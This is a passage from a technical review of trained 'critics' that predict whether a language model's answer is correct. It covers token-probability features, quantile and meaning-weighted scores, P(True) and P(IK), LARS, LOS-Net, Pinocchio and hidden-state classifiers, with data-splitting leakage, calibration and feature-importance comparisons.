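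Dividing by length removes the automatic penalty on longer answers, but easy tokens then raise the average and obscure the doubtful ones, as they did with long names. If the model adds six predictable tokens to answer A, each with probability 0.99, A's mean log-probability rises from −0.380 to −0.158. That is better than B's −0.163, even though the doubtful token in A is no more probable than before.

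Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found both effects in real outputs. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a rule decides whether to keep its answer or pass the question to a larger model. The small model was FLAN-T5 Base and the larger one was FLAN-T5 Large. In French-to-English translation, a rule based on the sum passed on too many of the long translations, and a rule based on the mean passed on too many of the short ones. The small model was usually least certain at the start of a translation, and the average token probability rose with position, so the additional later tokens in a long translation raised its mean.

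The longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over, and a standard quality score tended to fall as length rose. A rule given the true quality of both models' translations also passed more of the long ones to the second model, though the tendency was weaker than with the sum. Correcting fully for length would therefore have discarded some information about quality. A critic can also learn to use length, which becomes a problem when length is linked to correctness only in its training data.

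### Quantiles in a learned rule

Sums and means can hide a single low-probability token among many high-probability ones, so Gupta and colleagues tried quantiles of the token probabilities. In translation, the minimum picked out outputs with repetitions or with "??" in place of a character the model could not write. The 0.8-quantile picked out short, uncertain outputs, since a long translation usually has enough high-probability tokens at the end to bring its 0.8-quantile close to 1.

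In the invented example, the minimum ranks B above A, while the 0.8-quantile ranks A (0.9) above B (0.85). Gupta and colleagues found that the best quantile also varied between real tasks. They plotted the cascade's quality against the share of questions passed on, and scored each rule by the area under the curve (higher is better). On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the minimum scored 0.631 and the 0.8-quantile scored 0.691. On questions in Swahili, the minimum scored 0.166 and the 0.8-quantile scored 0.140.

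No single quantile worked everywhere, so the researchers trained a five-layer network to combine several. Its inputs were a fixed set of quantiles, the sum and the mean. Quantiles give the network the same number of inputs whether an answer has four tokens or 400. Feeding in the raw token probabilities, padded with zeros to a common length, often worked poorly.

The network was trained to predict the benefit of passing a question to the large model, not whether the small model's answer was correct. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the training label was 1 if the large model was right and the small model was wrong, and 0 otherwise. A question that both models got wrong was therefore labelled 0, because passing it on would gain nothing. For translation, the target was the difference in quality between the two models' outputs.

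| Task | Sum | Mean | Best of three fixed quantiles | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| TriviaQA | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| German-to-French translation | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.404 |
| Questions in Indonesian | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.235 |

The learned rule matched or beat every fixed score on 10 of the 17 datasets. On the other seven, its largest shortfall was 0.012, on the Indonesian questions. Gupta and colleagues concluded that it was the most consistent method, which seems fair, though the gains outside MNLI and TriviaQA were mostly tiny. Adding hidden states from both models raised the score further on several classification tasks. FLAN-T5 is small and old by current standards, but many later critics also use a trained model to weigh a fixed list of summaries.

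### Weighting tokens by meaning

Quantiles pick out low-probability tokens regardless of what they contribute to the answer. The 0.3 in answer A might belong to the name that answers the question or to a filler word that the model could easily have replaced. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the answer "Mars is the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers the question, but an ordinary mean weights every token equally.

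MARS stands for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring. It multiplies the token probabilities after raising each to a power:

score = Π *pₜ*^*wₜ*, where *wₜ* = 1/(2*L*) + *uₜ*/2

Here *uₜ* is the importance of token *t*, and the importances in an answer sum to 1. Setting every *wₜ* to 1/*L* gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of the mean log-probability. MARS divides half the total weight equally among the tokens and the other half in proportion to their importance.

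Answer A has a geometric mean of 0.68. Its MARS score falls to 0.45 if the 0.3 token has all the importance and rises to 0.78 if one of the 0.9 tokens has it. Answer B scores 0.85 whichever token matters, because its tokens are equally probable.

To measure how important each phrase in an answer is, Bakman and colleagues remove one phrase at a time. They use an existing model, built to compare an answer with a reference, to measure how well the shortened answer matches the original. A phrase is important if removing it makes the match much worse. They work with phrases because names such as "William Shakespeare" belong together, and they divide a phrase's importance equally among its tokens.

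The final step uses an exponential function to turn these judgements into importance weights that sum to 1. A difference of 0.05 between two phrases gives one about 150 times the weight of the other, so a single phrase will often receive nearly all the weight. Running the comparison model once for each phrase is slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a network of 110 million parameters to find the phrases and estimate their importance in one pass.

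The importance model weights words without regard to whether the answer is correct. It would give "Venus" in "Venus is the Red Planet" as much weight as "Mars", so MARS helps only if the target model gave "Venus" a lower probability than it would have given "Mars". MARS also replaces the mean in scores that use several sampled answers, including semantic entropy.

### Order and change over time

The sum, mean, minimum, variance and quantiles do not depend on token order, so moving the 0.3 in answer A from the end to the beginning leaves them all unchanged. Its position could still be informative, because a model whose token probabilities start low and then rise may be working toward an answer, while one whose probabilities drop at the end may be guessing.

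Grünefeld and colleagues treat the token-level numbers as a time series and summarise it with five features: the means of its early, middle and late parts, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and *r*², which measures how well the line fits. For answer A, the slope of the log-probability is −0.33 per token, with an *r*² of 0.60. If the token with probability 0.3 came first, the slope would be +0.33. Answer B has a slope of 0.

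Computing these five features for six series gives 30 in all. Three of the series describe the next token: its entropy, *p*(1 − *p*), and the sensitivity of its probability to small changes in the model's parameters. The other three apply the same measures to the model's final answer, based on how probable that answer was at each point in the trace given only the text so far. Calculating this takes a second pass through the model at every step, and the sensitivity measure also requires access to the parameters, so a critic with access only to ordinary log-probabilities can't use these features.

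Another time-based feature, used in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), is the largest jump in log-probability between neighbouring tokens, which is 1.10 in answer A and 0 in answer B. The paper's 33 features for each answer also cover the last token, the last three tokens and the share of positions where the model did not write its most probable token. Some of the features repeat others, as in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' list. The "length-normalised sequence log-probability" is another name for the mean log-probability, and perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability).

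Pawar and colleagues compute these features for ten sampled answers to the same question, then take means, variances and extremes across the ten. Like semantic entropy, these statistics describe the question as a whole, so they cannot help choose among the ten answers.

### Regions of a long trace

The final answer barely affects the mean log-probability of an entire reasoning trace. If the probability of one token in a four-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the answer's mean log-probability falls by 0.27. The mean over a 5,000-token trace containing that answer falls by 0.0002.

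Zhou and colleagues therefore average over a chosen set of positions *I*:

*S* = (1/|*I*|) Σ *sₜ*, summed over *t* in *I*

where *sₜ* is any token-level feature. They compare the reasoning, the summary that follows it and the final-answer span. Markers in the model's output separate the reasoning from the summary, and the answer span lies within the summary, so those two regions overlap. A final-answer feature doesn't exist if the model never gets that far. Grünefeld and colleagues discarded responses without a final answer, even after giving their two reasoning models extra tokens to finish, and lost about 10% of those models' samples.

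Windows don't require finding such boundaries. A prefix window covers the first *n* tokens and a suffix window the last *n*. Zhou and colleagues score the whole trace when it is shorter than the window, so the prefix and suffix then contain the same text. They also describe two features from *Deep Think with Confidence*, the mean over a final stretch of the trace and the lowest mean in any sliding window. With windows of two tokens, the lowest mean log-probability in answer A is −0.65, between its overall mean of −0.38 and its single-token minimum of −1.20. A wider window is less sensitive to one unlikely token but better at detecting a whole passage with low probabilities.

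Khanmohammadi and colleagues instead divide the trace into chunks, starting a new one at keywords that suggest the model is checking itself or changing direction. They describe each chunk with 41 numbers: the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each of their ten token-level features, plus the chunk's length. They keep the chunks in order.

### When only the top few probabilities are available

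An interface that returns only the *k* most probable tokens limits which features a critic can use. The log-probability of the written token is still available if the interface reports it separately. The top-two margin requires two candidates, and the logit gap that Zhou and colleagues used requires twenty. The returned probabilities sum to the exact top-*k* mass, and subtracting that from 1 gives the tail mass, but not how it is divided among the remaining tokens.

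Zhou and colleagues approximate the entropy by adding up only the terms for the top 20 tokens. This can make a very uncertain model look certain. If 50,000 tokens were equally probable, the full entropy would be 10.8, but the top 20 would contribute only 0.004. No real model produces a distribution that flat, but the error grows as more of the probability falls outside the top 20.

Pawar and colleagues instead rescale the returned probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the flat example, this gives an entropy of 3.0, the highest possible for 20 candidates. However, the rescaled entropy doesn't reflect how much probability is missing. A pair of candidates with probability 0.45 each gets an entropy of 0.69, and so does a pair with 0.05 each, although the second pair leaves 90% of the probability unaccounted for.

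When a model returns only one candidate per token, the rescaled probability is always 1 and the entropy is always 0. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for five candidates per token but got one. Of their 33 features, 18 depend on the alternative candidates. Their simplest score adds the average entropy to the variance in mean log-probability across the ten sampled answers, so for GPT-5.4 the score was just the variance.

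They also measured how performance changed with the number of candidates kept. On about 200 finance and law questions, going from one candidate to three raised the AUROC of the simple score from 0.621 to 0.721, and that of a trained classifier that also used the meanings of the sampled answers from 0.634 to 0.741. Answers to these questions often depend on an exact date, name or amount, so it may help to know whether the model was close to writing a different one. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase copied from a passage, the same change raised the classifier's AUROC only from 0.767 to 0.768.

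## How a critic is trained

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained an early critic called P(IK). They also tried P(True), a method that needs no training and that many later papers use for comparison.

### P(True) and P(IK)

To compute P(True), researchers sample an answer from a model, show the same model the question and the answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. This is still a token probability, but there are only two options, so the probability is no longer split among different ways of phrasing the same answer.

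Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, mathematical word problems and code. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 0.5 for most answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, but less for code and word problems than for short answers.

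P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer. It estimates, from the question alone, how often the model will answer correctly. To train it, researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They then added an output layer that produces one number at the last token of the question, and trained this layer and the language model together.

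On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. This AUROC compares questions that the model usually answers correctly with questions that it doesn't, whereas most later papers compare individual answers. P(IK) doesn't depend on the answer, so all answers to the same question get the same score, and the AUROC among them is exactly 0.5.

A high P(IK) doesn't always require knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the team compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but swapping their training labels had only a small effect.

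Training on a single kind of question also limited P(IK). When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Adding arithmetic, code and missing-word tasks to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.752, even though the data still included nothing from GSM8K.

### Collecting and grading answers

Researchers train later critics in similar steps. They first need questions with known answers, and the target model has to get a fair number of them wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in 1,000 answers, which gives a critic little to learn from. Hayes and colleagues therefore preferred benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. They left out MMLU as too easy and FrontierMath, a set of mathematical problems, as too hard.

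The next step is to sample answers. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) took six per question, always including the most probable one, and removed duplicates. This gives the critic more varied answers to learn from, but it changes the proportion that are correct. If five of the six samples are the same correct answer and the sixth is wrong, removing duplicates lowers the proportion of correct answers from five-sixths to half.

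A critic can only learn to predict the labels its grader assigns. Liu and colleagues counted an answer to a question as correct if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.3. "Percy Shelley" shares one of its two words with the reference answer "Mary Shelley", so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct. A critic trained on such labels learns to give some wrong names a high probability of being right. Hayes and colleagues found problems in only 18 of the 12,972 labels they checked, but their graders mostly used exact or approximate matching.

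The researcher then computes the critic's inputs. If the target model's own probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can run a second model on the finished answer and record the probability it assigns to each token given the preceding ones.

### Splitting the data by question

Researchers must test the critic on questions that were not in its training data. Holding back only some of the answers to the training questions isn't enough, because the critic can learn which questions the target model tends to get right.

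Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. A critic that ignores the answers and has only memorised which half each question is in will have an AUROC of 0.90 on further answers to the same questions, but 0.5 on new questions.

Assigning answers to the two sets at random almost guarantees this overlap. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) gives the calculation for ten answers per question, each with a 75% chance of going into the training set. The chance that a question has answers in both sets is

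1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

Splitting by question gives training and test sets of nearly the same size as random splitting does, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which method a paper used. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out that answer formats and signs of difficulty can leak from the training set to the test set even when the reasoning traces differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that random splitting inflated the results in earlier versions of the work. The paper now keeps all answers to a question in the same set and resamples whole questions to compute confidence intervals, because answers to the same question are not independent.

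Splitting the data by question is sometimes not enough to prevent leakage between training and test data. ScientistQA contains several questions about each scientist, so a critic can learn about a person from a training question and use this on a test question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect with answers from a Mistral model. A small network trained on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.867 with a random split, but only 0.681 when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split. Another detector dropped only from 0.846 to 0.824, so the size of the overestimate depends on the method as well as the data.

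Overlap between training and test data can also make a critic look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the classifier then gave both the same label. Its accuracy was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56.

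### Fitting and recalibrating

Most of the critics in this section learn by minimising cross-entropy loss. For an answer with label *y* and predicted probability *f*, the loss is

−[ *y* log *f* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*) ]

The loss is small when the critic makes a confident correct prediction and very large when it makes a confident mistake. As in next-token training, the average loss is lowest when the prediction matches the observed frequency. For the trivia question with 20 correct answers out of 30, the best prediction is a P(IK) of 2/3.

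The same holds for any group of answers with identical inputs. Liu and colleagues cite the general result that a critic with unlimited data, able to learn any function, would minimise this loss by outputting exactly the probability that an answer is correct given its inputs. Real critics have limited data and can fit chance patterns in the training set. Yaldiz and colleagues stopped training after five passes through the data because their critic began to overfit.

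The critic's output may still be too high or too low on new questions, so the last step is to recalibrate it with graded answers not used for training or testing. The researcher can use Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Hayes and colleagues applied isotonic regression with 100 labelled answers from each target model and reduced the ECE on one set of responses from 0.096 to 0.063.

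Unlike Platt scaling, isotonic regression can change the AUROC, because it can map different scores to the same value and so create ties. It raised the AUROC of verbalised confidence from 0.610 to 0.644, probably by merging scores in ranges where higher confidence had gone with lower accuracy.

### Four numbers from token probabilities

A critic must give identical inputs the same score, so it can't distinguish two answers if its inputs for them are the same. This most limits the critics in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues, 2024), which receive only four numbers. The table shows these numbers for answers A and B from the previous section. As before, *p* is the probability of the written token and *p*₁ is that of the most probable token. The lowest probability in the vocabulary is *p*ₘᵢₙ.

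| Feature | Formula, over all tokens in the answer | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | min *p* | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Average token probability | mean *p* | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Maximum deviation | max (*p*₁ − *p*) | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum spread | min (*p*₁ − *p*ₘᵢₙ) | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The deviation is zero because both answers consist entirely of their most probable tokens. In a real vocabulary, the least probable token has almost zero probability, so the spread would nearly equal the minimum token probability. With greedy decoding, the four features therefore contain only about two separate pieces of information. The features differ more when another model supplies the probabilities, which is how Quevedo and colleagues usually computed them.

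The two critics trained on these features were a logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The neural network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and can also learn how features interact, for example that a low minimum matters only if the average is low too.

The main test was HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each question, document or conversation with a right answer and a hallucinated one. Quevedo and colleagues trained the network on 10% of the answers and tested it on the rest. With the best choice of model to supply the probabilities, it was 98% accurate on summaries, 95% on questions and 66% on conversations. ChatGPT had scored 59%, 63% and 72% on the same tasks when asked to spot the hallucinations.

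But the critics worked about as well without the question or document. With probabilities from BART, an older model, accuracy on summaries rose from 77% to 99% when the researchers left out the document. The critic couldn't check a summary against a missing document, so it must have used something else. Quevedo and colleagues suspect a pattern in how the benchmark's creators produced the answers. ChatGPT generated the hallucinated versions, and the critic may have learned to recognise its writing.

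The paper also describes splitting the data by answer, which could put the two answers in a pair on opposite sides of the split. This probably matters less here, because it is hard to identify a question from four numbers. On a separate set of true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, the method did worse than the existing baseline.

Some recent critics use this basic design with more features, none of which identify the words in the answer. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a logistic classifier that uses the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the token log-probabilities and adds only two milliseconds per answer. Pawar and colleagues combine their 33 token features with semantic-entropy features in one classifier.

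### Whole next-token distributions

*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic most of the token probability distribution at every step, rather than summary features chosen in advance. The probability of the written token alone doesn't show how the model divided the remaining probability among the alternatives.

LOS-Net, a critic by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, sorts the token probabilities at each position and keeps the top 1,000. It also receives the probability and rank of the token the language model wrote. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes the positions in order and produces one score. The network has about a million parameters and takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that such a network can approximate scores like the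 mean and minimum as closely as desired, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find the best score.

The table gives the AUROC for answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, IMDB has film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and Movies has questions about film roles. The middle column shows results for the better of two critics that received only the probability and rank of each token the model wrote.

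| Target model and dataset | Best fixed score | Written tokens only | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.620 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Mistral, Movies | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 |
| Llama, IMDB | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| Llama, Movies | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 |

The other probabilities in the distribution added between 0.02 and 0.06. The very large gains on IMDB came mostly from training, since a critic that used only the written tokens achieved most of them. IMDB has only two possible labels, so a critic may be able to learn habits of the target model that are specific to this task. LOS-Net did not beat the fixed scores when applied unchanged to another dataset or target model. After brief further training there, it beat them in 30 of 36 cases.

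Sorting the token probabilities makes the inputs comparable across models with different vocabularies, but it also removes the identity of every token. LOS-Net can detect that another token was almost as likely as the one the model wrote, but not whether that token was a synonym or part of a different answer.

Few interfaces return 1,000 candidates. *HALT* (2026) takes a similar approach but uses only the top 20 log-probabilities at each step. It adds five features, including the rank of the written token, the entropy among the other candidates and a measure of change from step to step.

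### Tokens together with their probabilities

Yaldiz and colleagues trained a critic called LARS, which receives the text as well as the token probabilities. Its input is the question, followed by each token of the answer and that token's probability. LARS is based on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters designed to classify text rather than write it.

RoBERTa represents each token as a long vector, so LARS converts the probabilities into vectors too. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, with boundaries based on the probabilities in the training data, and gives each bin its own block of positions in the vector. With eight bins and a vector of 768 numbers, for example, each block has 96 positions. A probability in the third bin has the same nonzero value in positions 193 to 288 and zeros everywhere else. The bins are easy to tell apart, but two probabilities in the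 same bin get the same vector.

Reading the answer's words along with their probabilities lets the critic interpret the same probability differently in different answers. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, even though it was about equally accurate on both. A fixed formula would therefore score the dates too highly, while LARS can learn to correct for this. In another example from Yaldiz and colleagues, an answer says that the tallest building "might be Burj Khalifa". The model may give "might" a high probability even though the word expresses doubt.

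LARS was trained on answers that GPT-3.5 had graded, using each dataset's training questions, and tested on other questions. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, LARS reached an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.697 for the mean log-probability and 0.751 for MARS, a fixed score that weights tokens by meaning. Semantic entropy reached 0.795 but needed five sampled answers. LARS beat the best fixed scores with as few as 1,000 labelled questions.

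A version of LARS that received only the question and answer text, but was otherwise the same, scored 0.750, so including the probabilities raised the score by about 0.10. A small network that received only the probabilities scored 0.721. Because its architecture differs from that of the text-only version, its lower score doesn't show that text is more useful than probabilities.

Unlike LOS-Net, LARS doesn't receive the alternatives to each token. Its base model, RoBERTa, can process only fairly short inputs, so LARS is unsuitable for long reasoning traces unless the base model is replaced.

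### Adding hidden states

Liu and colleagues train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on hidden states and features based on probability and entropy. They argue that hidden states could contain extra information about correctness because language models are trained to predict text. If a model were instead trained with cross-entropy to predict correctness, and learned to do so perfectly, its output would contain everything the input could reveal about correctness. Next-token training doesn't guarantee this, so the hidden states may contain useful information that the output lacks, though experiments are needed to check.

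The table compares grey-box, white-box and black-box critics by AUROC on TriviaQA and on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. The black-box critic took its hidden states and probabilities from a different model than the one that answered.

| Target model and dataset | Best fixed score | Grey-box critic | White-box critic | Black-box critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
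| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-7B, CoQA | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CoQA | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| LLaMA3-8B, CoQA | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.745 |

Training on probability features alone helped only a little for Gemma and LLaMA3. Adding hidden states helped more, especially for LLaMA2. The best fixed score varied from row to row, so someone without labels wouldn't know which one to choose. The grey-box critic avoids this problem by learning to combine the scores.

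The black-box critic did best on LLaMA2's answers, where it used Gemma-7B. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma contained better information about whether these answers were right. If so, the critic was partly checking the answers against information from Gemma, as well as estimating LLaMA2's uncertainty. On LLaMA3's trivia answers, the same method did slightly worse than the best fixed score.

Researchers have to train a new critic for each language model if the critic uses hidden states. The hidden-state vectors may differ in length between models, and even vectors of the same length represent information differently.

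### Reading only the question and answer

Pinocchio, the critic from Hayes and colleagues, works only from text and images. Besides the question and answer, the prompt can include the names of the benchmark and target model. It ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The critic's output is a single token, and its score comes from the logits *z* of these two options:

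P(correct) = exp(*z*ᵢᵢ) / (exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(*z*ᵢᵢ))

This resembles P(True), except that the judge is a separate model trained on graded answers. The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts text and images. They trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, here less than 1% of the total. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs. In a separate test, reading the score from the logits gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.749 when the critic wrote out a probability as a number.

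The training set contained 32,419 responses to questions from 20 benchmarks:

| Target model | Training responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 4,960 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4,956 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4,892 |
| Kimi 3 | 4,697 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4,618 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4,584 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3,712 |

Just over half of the responses were to questions with images, because strong models still make many errors on these. Hayes and colleagues used 85% of the data for training and 15% for testing. They kept all seven models' responses to a question in the same set, so that the critic couldn't learn how hard a question was from six models' responses and then be tested on the seventh's.

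Pinocchio scored an AUROC of 0.863 on the test responses (95% confidence interval 0.847 to 0.879). Among baselines that needed only one response and covered the full test set, the best scored 0.649 by combining the target model's stated confidence with the length of its response. GPT-5-mini, asked to judge the answers without special training, scored 0.532. On the text questions alone, Pinocchio scored 0.868, and TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model not trained on these tasks, scored 0.666.

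These are large differences, but none of the baselines was another text-based critic trained on the same responses. The comparison therefore shows the value of training on thousands of graded answers more than the value of Pinocchio's design. The AUROC also varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, a mixed set of mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average over the 20 benchmarks was 0.793, lower than the overall AUROC of 0.863, probably because some of the overall score comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

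Making the critic larger had almost no effect. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861 on text responses, and the eight-billion version had 0.859 on the full mixture. The amount of training data mattered more, although 5,000 examples were enough to reach 96% of the full performance. Critics this small probably can't answer many of the questions that GPT-5.6 gets wrong, so Pinocchio's predictions probably depend mostly on other evidence, such as the type of question and the way the answer is written.

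The critic needs enough of the answer to find this evidence. Hayes and colleagues normally gave it the first 800 characters, and cutting this to 200 lowered the AUROC to 0.790. Pinocchio uses the answer as well as the question, since it can rank different models' answers to the same question better than chance. But if one model confidently recalls an answer and another guesses exactly the same text, Pinocchio can score them differently only if it is given the optional model name.

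## Which signals predict correctness

Pinocchio and LOS-Net differ in their training data, target models and test questions as well as their inputs, so comparing their AUROCs doesn't show which inputs are more useful. Researchers would need an experiment that varies only the inputs to determine that.

### Measuring the value of a feature

A researcher can train a critic on one feature alone, add the feature to a critic that already uses others, or remove it from the full set and measure the loss. These tests can give opposite results when features overlap, as entropy and log-probability usually do. Suppose that critics trained on different combinations of three features have these AUROCs:

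| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.72 |
| Log-probability | 0.71 |
| Answer length | 0.60 |
| Entropy and log-probability | 0.72 |
| Entropy and length | 0.76 |
| Log-probability and length | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.76 |

Used alone, entropy is the best feature and length is by far the worst. But removing entropy from the full set lowers performance by only 0.01, because log-probability contains nearly the same information, while removing length lowers it by 0.04. The Shapley value is a compromise between these two measures, averaging a feature's gain over every possible order of adding the features. The values are 0.105 for entropy, 0.095 for log-probability and 0.060 for length, which add up to the full critic's gain over guessing, 0.26.

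Coefficients are a less reliable measure of a feature's importance than methods that retrain the model, though they are quicker to obtain. If two features in a logistic regression are almost identical and on the same scale, weights of 2 and 0 give nearly the same predictions as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. Most software penalises large weights, so the result is close to 1 and 1. Adding a copy of a feature therefore roughly halves its coefficient, even though its connection with correctness hasn't changed.

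Importance scores from other kinds of classifier can mislead too, because many moderately useful features can together predict correctness better than a few strong ones. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) converted the hidden states at every layer of six models into next-token distributions and trained random forests on features of these distributions. Entropy and the log-probability of the written token, both at the final layer, had the highest importance scores. Yet forests that used only the earlier layers had higher AUROCs than forests that used only the final layer.

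### A benchmark of 347,496 reasoning traces

Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of signals on reasoning models. They gave about 62,000 questions to six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. After they discarded failed outputs, such as empty responses and endless repetition, 347,496 traces remained. They graded multiple-choice answers by string matching and the rest with GPT-5-nano.

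The researchers trained the critics on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets and tested them on six other datasets. In mathematics, for example, they trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. They calculated AUROC separately for each pair of test dataset and target model, then averaged the results. A critic therefore could not raise its score by learning that one benchmark is easier than another, which a pooled AUROC would have allowed.

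The table gives the main results. The spread is the standard deviation across target models, and the last column is the share of wrong answers that each method classified as wrong.

| Input | AUROC | Spread | ECE | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the target model | 0.603 | 0.06 | 0.279 | 14% |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.04 | 0.178 | 42% |
| Hidden states, convolutional network | 0.653 | 0.02 | 0.165 | 45% |
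| Hidden states, best graph network | 0.659 | 0.03 | 0.154 | 45% |
| Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.04 | 0.160 | 29% |
| Text with its division into chunks | 0.670 | 0.03 | 0.148 | 28% |

Moving from token statistics to text raises the AUROC by 0.033, which means the correct answer ranks above the incorrect one in 33 more of every 1,000 pairs. That gap is smaller than the spread of either method's scores across the target models. It could still be real, because every method scored the same six models, and one method could win by 0.03 on all of them even if both vary a lot from model to model. Checking this requires the difference on each model, which the averages don't show. The gap of 0.013 between text and the best use of hidden states is even less convincing.

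The two convolutional critics probably provide the fairest comparison between token probabilities and hidden states, because both process a sequence of chunks. Replacing a few dozen token statistics per chunk with hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.014.

More elaborate designs didn't help much either. A graph network that modelled the connections between all the chunks had an AUROC of 0.656, almost the same as the convolutional network's 0.653, and its calibration was worse. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the hidden states, summarised chunk by chunk, don't contain enough information. Another possibility is that they do contain it, but in a form that a critic trained on GSM8K can't use on MATH.

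The researchers call token-level uncertainty "strong but insufficient". "Strong" seems overstated for an AUROC of 0.639, though the signal clearly helps. The critic with token statistics also caught more wrong answers than the text critic, despite having a lower AUROC. This is possible because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while the share of errors caught is measured at a single threshold. The researchers conclude that a good critic needs both uncertainty signals and the meaning of the text. That is plausible, but no critic in their main comparison combined token statistics with text.

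### Level and slope

Token statistics can describe how uncertain a model was on average or how its uncertainty changed during the trace. Grünefeld and colleagues used 30 features, including both kinds, to predict correctness for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate critic for each model and dataset, then tested it on held-out questions from the same dataset. On GSM8K, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.772. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can learn interactions between features, averaged 0.750. Self-certainty, a fixed score, averaged 0.635.

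They also trained logistic regressions on parts of the feature set. These are the averages over the five models on GSM8K:

| Features | Number | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Next token: entropy | 5 | 0.723 |
| Next token: *p*(1 − *p*) | 5 | 0.700 |
| Next token: sensitivity to the model's parameters | 5 | 0.712 |
| Next token: all three measures | 15 | 0.762 |
| Final answer: all three measures | 15 | 0.688 |
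| Everything | 30 | 0.772 |

The features of the final answer have an AUROC of 0.688 alone, but adding them to the features of the next token raises AUROC by only 0.010. That gain hardly justifies the second pass they require here. Entropy alone comes within 0.05 of the full set's AUROC and takes much less computation than the sensitivity measure.

The averages hide large differences between models. For Llama 3.1, the five sensitivity features alone reached 0.778, close to the full set's 0.783. For Qwen 3, they reached only 0.549, while entropy reached 0.723.

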